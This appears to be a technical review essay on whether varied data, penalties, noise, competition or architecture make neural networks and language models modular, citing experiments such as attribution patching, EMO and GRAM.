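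The subnetworks could also be reused. To compute a(a + b), Shi and colleagues connected the addition subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork without retraining. They also computed a² and ab separately and passed the results to the addition subnetwork. Both arrangements recovered much of the whole network's accuracy, and they matched or exceeded it at penalty strengths of 5 and 10. Reuse also worked to some extent without a penalty, but the subnetworks were larger and more diffuse. Ordinary training on several tasks may therefore produce usable components even if they overlap too much to count as modules.

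That result is somewhat more encouraging than an earlier one for ordinary networks. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) tested whether networks use different modules for very different functions and the same module wherever they need the same function. It reports that the modules in typical networks tend not to support solutions that combine reusable parts. The experimenters in the newer study had to choose the components and connect them by hand, so they showed that the parts could be reused but did not show that the network reused them.

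The tasks also made specialisation easier than it would be in a language model. Each rule had its own output units, so units in the last hidden layer could specialise in one rule without the network having to determine when to use them. A language model has a single output head for all tasks and must infer from the context which task it is doing. Shi and colleagues say they don't know whether similar parts would appear when the tasks are implicit.

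They did find task-selective parts in a tiny transformer, which had two blocks and represented each position with 32 numbers. In 23 runs, retaining the weights for one rule preserved that rule better than the others, by an amount that varied between rules. But they trained the transformer only with an L1 penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether it needs the penalty to develop these parts.

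### What an L2 penalty leaves undone

Developers rarely train language models with an L1 penalty. They usually use weight decay, which resembles an L2 penalty, proportional to the square of each weight. Shi and colleagues compared L1 and L2 penalties in the larger network at a strength of 5. With L2, the subnetworks were larger and less accurate on their own rules, and M was lower in the deeper layers. A third penalty, proportional to the square root of each weight's size, worked about as well as L1.

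The difference in how the two penalties treat small weights helps to explain this. An L1 penalty pulls a weight towards zero equally hard however small the weight is, so it can remove any connection that helps the task less than it adds to the penalty. An L2 penalty's pull is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks and leaves many weak connections in place. At the same nominal strength, L1 pulls a weight of 0.1 towards zero five times as hard as L2, and a weight of 0.01 fifty times as hard. The published comparison used only one strength, which is a little unfair to L2 because a stronger L2 penalty might have done better.

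Weight decay can remove entire hidden units, much as L1 removes individual weights. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, so the path through it has strength c = uv. For a given c, the penalty $u^2+v^2$ is lowest when the two weights have the same magnitude, and it then equals 2|c|. The penalty is therefore proportional to the path's absolute strength, as under L1, and the weights of an unneeded unit can shrink to zero. But if the unit has several incoming weights, the penalty on them is still the sum of their squares, so a small stray connection into a useful unit adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though such connections must disappear for modules to form.

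The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that mixed text and ordinary (L2) weight decay would produce sharply separated modules. However, it used only five arithmetic rules and a small network, and language models train with different optimiser settings and a different kind of loss. Because L2 did not work as well as L1, the case that pretraining encourages modules needs some other source of pressure towards modularity.

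### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside the network is one such source. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports training small networks on four unrelated functions at once:

$$y_i=f_i(x_i)\quad\text{for } i=1,2,3,4$$

Each output depends on one input, so a network with three hidden layers of 32 units could in principle consist of four separate channels. The inputs varied independently, so every combination could occur. This division into subtasks is unusually clean compared with web text.

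Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit, with variance proportional to $|h|^{\alpha}$. When α = 0, active and quiet units receive equal noise. When α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, roughly as in many biological neurons, and when α = 2, it grows with the square of activity.

Without noise, or with equal noise for all units, the networks learned the functions but mixed the four channels. With α at 1 or 2, the hidden units formed four groups with different inputs. The tasks and the squared-error loss were the same in every case, so independent inputs and outputs were not enough to separate the channels.

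The mathematics explains why equal noise failed. If noise enters a hidden unit and passes through an outgoing weight w, it adds $w^2$ times its variance to the expected squared error. Summing over a network with one hidden layer gives an expected extra loss of

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum w^2|h|^{\alpha}$$

where σ sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, this is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is exactly an L2 penalty. Training with equal noise therefore has the same effect as weight decay on the outgoing weights, and the result supports the comparison of L1 and L2 by a different route.

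When α is above 0, a connection from a more active unit adds more error. Tangled networks often have to carry signals that they later cancel. For example, the tangled linear network from earlier recovers x by computing 2(x + y) − (x + 2y). The y terms cancel, but the noise added to x + y and x + 2y doesn't. If x and y are both 1 and α is 2, the extra error on this output is 25σ², compared with σ² if a single unit carries x.

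Some non-modular networks have the same average extra error as modular ones. This happens, for example, when one hidden unit carries $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and another carries $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, provided that x and y are independent and have equal variance. Consistent with this, a linear network trained with α = 2 to copy its four inputs stayed non-modular. Separation into modules depended on nonlinear units, and ReLU-type units worked better than units whose output levels off for large inputs.

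Stronger noise made the networks more modular, but it also made them less accurate when they were small enough for capacity to matter. A penalty on the product of squared outgoing weights and activity had a similar effect without the randomness. Networks that started out modular learned new tasks of the same kind from fewer examples and performed well on inputs outside the range of their training data. Despite these advantages, the networks without suitable noise didn't become modular.

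Another obstacle is that the number of training examples needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If covering each input takes ten values, covering every combination takes 10,000 examples for four inputs and 100 million for eight. The student network trained by Schug and colleagues didn't need exponentially many combinations, probably in part because it already had a modular design and only had to learn what each module should contain. An ordinary network also has to learn the modular structure itself.

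One common technique, dropout, does add noise that grows with activity. During training it switches off a random fraction of units and scales up the rest to compensate. For a unit with activity h and a dropout rate r, the variance this creates is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,h^2$$

which corresponds to α = 2. A dropout rate of just 1 per cent gives about the same variance as the noise that produced modules in this study. The two kinds of noise have different shapes, so they might not have the same effect. Many recent language models also train without dropout, because they see most of their data only once and have little need for its usual function of preventing memorisation.

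### Many tasks in recurrent networks

Brains are a poor guide to whether varied tasks alone produce modules, because brains are also under pressure to save energy and wiring. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and argues that artificial networks are a better test because they face no metabolic pressure. Neuroscientists have used recurrent networks this way for several years.

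In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network to perform 20 cognitive tasks, such as remembering a direction or deciding which of two signals was stronger. An instruction input specified the task. After training, many of the network's units fell into clusters that were active in different tasks, and the network could perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for others. This setup is closer to pretraining than the 2005 experiments were, because the loss was fixed, the tasks shared subtasks and the input identified the current task. The result is probably the best early evidence that a network can specialise without switching goals.

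When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the tasks one after another, with a method that protected earlier learning, its units became more mixed in the tasks they responded to. Changing the goal during training therefore didn't strengthen specialisation in this experiment. The experiment isn't a close test of MVG, because the network never had to return to earlier goals, but it shows that a network can learn tasks one at a time without keeping them separate internally.

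In 2024, Laura Driscoll and colleagues found that such networks contain what they called dynamical motifs, patterns of activity that carry out a particular computation over time. For example, several tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring of stable states to store it. Different tasks used the same motifs, much as both goals used the same XORs in the circuits. When the researchers removed a cluster of units, performance fell mainly on the tasks that used that cluster's motif.

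The motifs occupied distinct clusters of units when the units' activity could not be negative. Networks that allowed negative activity still reused motifs, but without the same clusters. Training on tasks with common subtasks may therefore lead a network to share computations, while the type of unit determines whether each shared computation has its own cluster. Nonnegative activity is also one of the constraints in the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues.

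*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between one task and many. Recurrent networks became more modular with multitask or incremental learning than with a single task. According to Shi and colleagues, the study links modularity to task demands, network capacity and how the network's connections grow. When Wu and colleagues kept a trained network's pattern of connections, reset the weights and trained it again, the modular pattern could improve learning, particularly when capacity was limited.

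This supports an effect of task variety, but learning many tasks also takes more of the network's capacity than learning one. A network with little spare capacity may have to reuse what it learns for a subtask across tasks, whereas a large one can learn the same subtask several times. More tasks could therefore raise modularity because they recombine subtasks, because they use up capacity, or both. Separating these explanations would require sets of tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how much they recombine subtasks.

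Recurrent networks also become more clearly divided when training penalizes connections. *Growing Brains* (2023) placed the units of a recurrent network in space and penalized longer connections more heavily while the network learned a set of compositional tasks. Units with similar functions ended up close together and connected, and the balance between performance and sparseness was better than with an ordinary L1 penalty or none. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, a similar penalty produced separate parts for moving along different axes in small networks that controlled an agent on a grid. When the agent had to identify the right key before moving, both parts still used the same information about the key, because the task required it.

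### Groups that compete

Competition can also force parts to specialise, without any penalty on connections. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 units in an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stayed active. An added loss, which didn't use the image labels, favoured a clear choice of group for each image and roughly equal use of the groups over many images.

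Rossigneux and Haroun trained networks on 100 classes of image, then measured how much information the most active group carried about the class. It was 0.649 with competition and 0.036 in an ordinary network, out of a possible 1.39. With competition, accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.8 per cent. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

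The ordinary network's low score isn't strong evidence that it lacked modules. The experimenters drew the boundaries between its groups in advance, and nothing in its training favoured them, so it might have had specialised parts spread across all four groups. Removing groups also gave a less one-sided result. In the layer with the scores above, removing a group lowered accuracy on its own classes more than on the others, by 11.0 points in the network with competition and 10.6 in the ordinary one. In the next layer the two networks differed much more, at 18.2 points and 6.8.

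Rossigneux and Haroun also tried the added loss without switching off the other groups during training. The groups still became associated with different classes, but they didn't work reliably on their own because each had learned to depend on the others. A penalty that concentrated connections inside the groups encouraged structural modularity, but the information score was only 0.049. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) likewise found that only extreme structural modularity led to functional modularity.

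Some language models have competition between subnetworks built into their architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the experts specialise, the varied text may determine what they specialise in, but the designer supplied the separate parts and the need to choose between them. A dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, is a harder case for the comparison with MVG.

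### Varied data or a pressure to separate?

Requirement 5 of the selection argument was that something must favour the modular solution over others that perform equally well. Results from trained networks suggest that this requirement matters a great deal. Ordinary training mixed four unrelated functions with independent inputs, although these are about as separable as tasks can be. The five arithmetic rules shared subtasks, but they separated cleanly only once the L1 penalty was strong enough.

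The bright-pixel experiment of Dorrell and colleagues comes closest to testing varied data and energy constraints in one setting. The network kept its variables separate when it had the energy constraints and the data covered the full range of combinations. It mixed them when the extreme combinations were missing, and also when the data were complete but the constraints were absent. Both factors were therefore necessary in that network. The data determined which variables could be separated, and the constraints favored separating them.

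Gradient descent seems to need such a pressure even when training switches between tasks. In the experiments with blocked training, the network with two gated matrices specialised only when its gates learned quickly and had a suitable penalty. This weakens one reason for thinking that a fixed loss is the main obstacle to modules in language models.

The multitask recurrent networks are the best counterexample to the claim that varied data alone don't make networks modular. Their units formed clusters without an L1 penalty or explicit competition, and Wu and colleagues found more modularity with many tasks than with one. But nonnegative units favoured clusters, and limited capacity may have done so too. Ordinary features of a network can thus supply some of the pressure towards modularity that other experiments added deliberately. Language models have nonlinear units, finite capacity and optimisers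 that treat each weight separately, so they may have such pressure even though their loss lacks an L1 term.

We can't estimate precisely from these experiments how strong it would have to be. Some researchers measured groups in the connections, while others measured the variables that each unit encodes, the effect of removing weights, or the information in a choice of group. A network could score highly on one of these measures and poorly on another. Most of the networks had between about two thousand and two million weights, compared with billions in a language model. Most of the tasks also had separate outputs or an explicit cue.

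Scale could increase or decrease modularity. A network with 900 hidden units can easily have separate units for each of five rules, but a language model has to fit in a great many skills of very unequal importance. Limited capacity may lead it to learn one shared part for a common subtask instead of several copies. It may also lead the model to use the same units for several rare subtasks, which would seldom interfere with each other because they seldom occur together. Common subtasks could then become fairly modular while rare ones still shared units, even though the model learned both from the same mixed text with the same loss.

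## What do the training runs of language models show?

Trained language models contain neurons that matter much more for some kinds of task than for others, although the loss does not reward keeping tasks apart. The broadest evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, in which Pengrui Han and colleagues at MIT examined six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists have linked to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

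### Which neurons does a task need?

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons behind such answers, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives neuron i the score

$$a_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

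Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activity on the altered one, and m is how strongly the model's output favors the original prompt's correct answer over the other answer. The score is zero if the neuron has the same activity on both prompts or has no effect on m. If its activity is 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activity raises m by 0.1, the score is 0.15. Giving the neuron its activity from the altered prompt would then lower m by about 0.15. This is only a linear estimate, but it can be computed for all the neurons at once, and each of these models has more than a million.

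Each task's set contained the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores for that task. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

They then tested whether disrupting one task's neurons affects other tasks. While the model worked on a second task, they replaced the activity of the first task's neurons with the activity those neurons would have had on an altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

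| Domain of the damaged neurons | Tasks in domain | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

About two thirds of the same-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, so it dominates the average. If each domain counted equally, the average fall within a domain would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant on its own.

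This kind of damage also feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. Setting formal-reasoning neurons to zero instead, in one Qwen model, lowered performance by 6.2 points within the domain and 0.7 elsewhere. The effect was much smaller but still concentrated in the domain, so these models have some functional modularity.

The specialisation is strongest in a small fraction of neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. Damaging that many neurons in the Qwen model lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points in the others.

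Similar wording doesn't seem to explain the result. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by the similarity of their sentences scored at most 0.39. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Grouping the tasks by overlap among its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

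The separation therefore seems to depend on a model's ability to do the tasks. But the six larger models have about 200 to 1,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 and were trained on more text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of varied data. The larger models had also been trained further to follow instructions. Han and colleagues cite evidence that such training largely preserves a model's circuits, but they did not track when the separation formed.

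The paper suggests that modularity arises from a need to avoid interference between computations. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for instance, may require a model to infer motives, rule out suspects and work out the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons could keep these computations from disturbing one another, and could keep learning in one domain from damaging what the model has learned in another. Varied text would then be a cause of modularity even under a fixed loss, but the paper does not test this explanation.

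### Do different tasks reuse the same neurons?

If pretraining acts as a modularly varying environment, it should produce parts that several tasks share, as well as separation between domains. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words use many of the same neurons, and that mathematics shares more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, reports similar reuse within grammar.

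Shared neurons don't necessarily carry out a shared subtask, though. The attribution scores come only from the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, so some neurons common to arithmetic and code may help the model output a number without helping to calculate it. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Pre-carved Niches* found that changing the answer word in artificial prompts replaced about 85 per cent of a task's selected neurons. A better test of reuse would damage the neurons for one suspected subtask, such as multiplying, and check whether performance falls on every task that requires multiplication but not on similar tasks without it.

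### The first steps of training

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Guangqi Li and Yongxin Li trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights from scratch and used attribution patching at every step to locate the neurons important for 14 tasks. Eight of the tasks test language, four test physical reasoning and two test reasoning about other minds. These are three domains, although the paper describes four.

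They selected the top 1 per cent of neurons for each task, or 983, and measured overlap as the share of those neurons that a second task also used. By chance, two tasks would share about 1 per cent. Before training, when the weights were still random, two of the grammar tasks already shared 15.3 per cent. Both required a noun to agree with "that" or "those", one with regular plurals such as "boys" and the other with irregular plurals such as "axes". The overlap was nearly the same with other random starting weights.

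A likely reason for the overlap is that both tasks use prompts that end in the same few words. With random weights, changing "that" to "those" changes the neurons' activity in the same way whatever noun comes next, so the overlap requires no learned computation. Around 40 per cent of the neurons selected for these two tasks were in the first layer.

A third task put an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes". This task had no selected neurons in the first layer. Pythia's architecture would explain this, because its first-layer neurons receive only the current word, and both prompts end in "bad". But inserting a random word in a similar place didn't have the same effect, and Li and Li don't settle on a cause.

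Training then raised the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks to 53.6 per cent by step 85. In one run, most of the rise came in two periods, starting with a jump at step 19 and ending with a larger one at step 80. The other run had its main jumps at similar times. Li and Li call this "lock-in", but the group of shared neurons kept changing. Of the 2,303 neurons that were ever in the group in one run, only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80. The overlap also fell and rose again between steps 114 and 116, by about as much as in the largest jump, and Li and Li could not identify why. The jumps are therefore weak evidence for a lasting division of labour.

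They also looked for competition between tasks by recording each neuron's gradients, the size of its weights and of their updates, and its contribution to changes in each task's loss. Neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks received between 2.25 and 2.73 times as much gradient as the neurons for the adjective task. This hardly affected the size of the updates, presumably because the Adam optimiser scales each weight's steps to the size of its gradients. The weights of the neurons that received less gradient didn't shrink either. Unequal gradients therefore don't explain how the groups formed.

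Learning seems to matter more, since overlap rose clearly only among language tasks, which were also the tasks the model was learning. For most of the first 85 steps, pairs of physical reasoning tasks shared only about 1.02 times as many neurons as pairs of tasks from different domains. This agrees with the GPT-2 comparison, although here too the model could learn only the linguistic tasks.

Li and Li conclude that avoiding interference "cannot be the origin" of the partition, because part of the partition exists before learning and because signs of conflict between tasks differed between the two runs. In one run, the tasks' gradients agreed less as the group of shared neurons grew, then more after it shrank. In the other, this conflict was much weaker.

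The random-weight result rules out interference as the cause of the initial overlap, but it doesn't explain why the overlap more than tripled during training. It also provides little evidence about separation between domains. Two nearly identical grammar tasks came to share more neurons, whereas the interference explanation is mainly about dissimilar tasks coming to share fewer. The model also hadn't learned the physical tasks, so language learning had hardly any physical reasoning to disturb. The longest series covers 165 steps, or about 350 million tokens, which is roughly a tenth of one per cent of a full Pythia training run, so interference could still shape the network later.

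Random weights are still a valuable control because they show that a pattern of overlapping neurons can come from the prompts and the architecture alone. Both runs used the same stream of text, so the experiment did not vary the data.

### A skill that needs broader data

A network's training data can determine whether it learns a skill at all. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extended the artificial tasks that researchers had used to test the quantisation model. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to decide whether the sum of four particular bits was odd or even. A fifth task combined these by requiring the same decision about all sixteen bits.

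When the training data contained all five tasks, four simple and one combined, in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples. When the data contained only the combined task, none did. The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer learned the four simple tasks and the second combined their answers, so the network didn't have to learn the sixteen-bit rule directly.

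Networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from the simple tasks, though they learned more slowly and only 19 of 40 succeeded. They have no second hidden layer to combine the first layer's outputs, so the broad data must also have helped in some other way.

These results support the idea that varied data can teach reusable subtasks. But the four simple tasks appeared either alone or all together, so the network never had to combine them in different ways. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as contrived and don't claim equally strong effects in real data.

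### Skills that don't come apart

Even when a network reuses simple skills, its neurons may not divide neatly between them. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks. Each family had three simple tasks and one that combined them. No task used bits from both families, so the networks could have kept the two entirely apart.

To test for this, the researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for one family's combined task, then trained the smaller network briefly on that task. They removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the skill. The smaller network could often still recover some of the other family's combined task, so the two skills had shared neurons. The amount of sharing depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks the skills separated well.

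Further training with a penalty produced a cleaner separation. If g is the group of weights attached to one neuron, the penalty is proportional to

$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

This is an L1 penalty on whole neurons, so it can remove a neuron entirely. After 10,000 steps of training on only the wanted task with the penalty, the researchers could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted task. As in the small multitask networks, separable tasks weren't enough to make a network reliably modular without an added pressure.

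Their result in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, was even less clear-cut. They removed neurons with low attribution scores for predicting Python code, then trained the model further on Python. After moderate retraining, it did no better than a model from which they had removed neurons at random, so the method had not found a set of "Python neurons" worth keeping.

This seems to contradict the finding of specialised neurons in the larger models, but the tests were very different. Han and colleagues damaged a tiny set of neurons and measured the immediate effect on narrow tasks. The Python test removed a large share of the neurons and gave the others time to take over. Python files also contain comments, numbers and logic, so predicting them may require most of a model's skills. A model with a few specialised neurons among many shared or replaceable ones could produce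 both results. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* similarly describes language models as forming distinct clusters but lacking the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems.

### Experts that stay together for a whole document

Some researchers have tried to make modules form more reliably during pretraining. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) starts with a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model of this kind, the router chooses experts separately for each token, so a single document may use nearly all of them. The experts often specialise in surface features such as prepositions or punctuation.

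EMO makes the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. The router first gives each token t a probability for every expert. If $p_t$ is this list of probabilities and the document has T tokens, the pool is

$$\mathcal D=\text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest values in } \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

Each token then uses eight experts from the pool, plus one that is always active. Different documents can have different pools, and nobody labels the documents by subject. The pool size d varies randomly during training so that the model works with subsets of many sizes. Wang and colleagues balance the use of experts across many documents, because the usual penalty for using some experts too often would work against small pools if applied to only a few documents at a time.

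They trained EMO and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. The complete models performed similarly, with EMO slightly behind on most tests. The difference appeared when the researchers kept only the experts most useful for a subject, such as mathematics or history:

| Experts kept | Fall in accuracy, EMO | Fall in accuracy, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
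| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Both cases used the same varied text, so the text can't explain the difference. EMO adds a reason to keep using the same parts throughout a document. This somewhat resembles keeping a goal for longer before switching, although EMO still updates its weights on a mix of documents.

But the test favours modules for whole subjects. The modules in the 2005 circuits matched the XORs that the goals shared, not complete goals. In language, an expert that handles prepositions in every kind of document is at least closer to such a shared subtask than an expert on history. The ordinary model's poor result therefore shows that no small set of its experts can handle a subject alone, but the model may still have reusable parts.

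### Steering what each module learns

A second method needs labels but gives the developer more control. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted to remove knowledge with dangerous uses, such as advanced virology, for most users while keeping it for trusted ones. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each feed-forward layer of a transformer. If $E_1$ is the main part of the layer and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the added modules, the output for an input h is

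$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_iE_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. For a batch of virology text, the program also switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. For general text, it always updates the main network and occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the network works whether or not the modules are present. Deleting the virology module after training should then remove most of the specialised knowledge.

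They tested this on models with 800 million weights, using general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared each model's loss with that of an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 means that a model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary transformer did halfway through its training. Roland and colleagues report these averages:

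| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The ordinary transformer scores 1 on everything by definition, but it has no dedicated part to delete. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to become uncertain about a subject, at first appeared to remove more knowledge than GRAM did, but retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, although a better unlearning method might have removed more of it.

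GRAM's scores on individual subjects indicate how much each subject shares with the rest of the data. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.76 on cybersecurity and 0.65 on nuclear physics, but 0.07 on Lisp. A model can apparently learn most of what helps it predict a cybersecurity paper from other text, while predicting Lisp depends much more on knowledge specific to Lisp. The cybersecurity result fits the view that varied documents have many subtasks in common.

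In GRAM, as in the "templated modularity" of the evolved circuits, people choose the division. In an experiment that comes closer to showing how modules might grow without such guidance, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data and let every unlabelled batch use and update the whole network. GRAM's score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled text as general. They suggest, but haven't directly tested, that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, similar unlabelled text mostly changes the same module. If they are right, mixed training may strengthen a division that something else has started.

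Other ways of encouraging modules have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues (2025), cited by Roland and colleagues, added a term to the loss that favours clusters with few connections between them. This produced smaller circuits but no greater specialisation by task. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) divided an already pretrained model into four experts modelled on human brain networks and used a special curriculum to make them specialise. Removing an expert caused large drops in performance on the tasks that needed it. Because the architecture and the curriculum supplied the division, the result doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining would have produced it.

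### Did varied data cause the structure?

The presence of modules is not enough to identify their cause. All six of the large models with specialised neurons were trained on varied text, so there was no comparable model with narrow training data. Their specialisation might come from the varied data, their size, the type of unit, the optimiser or the starting weights. The absence of modules is not enough to infer narrow training data either, because an ordinary mixture-of-experts model may lack groups of experts for whole subjects even when its training text is varied enough to support them, as EMO demonstrated with the same text.

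A direct test would train language models with the same number of tokens, architecture and starting weights, change only how the data combine subtasks, and then check the models for modules. No such experiment appears to have been published. Petty and colleagues held the total amount of text fixed in some of their runs with code, but they didn't look for modules, and changing the share of code also changes which subtasks the text contains.

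Artificial text would make the test easier, because researchers could choose the subtasks. One set of documents could always use subtasks A and B together and C and D together, while another used all six possible pairs. Each subtask would appear equally often in both sets. If varied combinations cause modularity, damaging the neurons for A should leave B intact more often in models trained on the second set. The experiment would need many random starting weights, because the amount of sharing varied so much between the networks of Michaud and colleagues. Researchers would also need to measure the networks before training, so they could subtract any overlap that the prompts produce in a random network.
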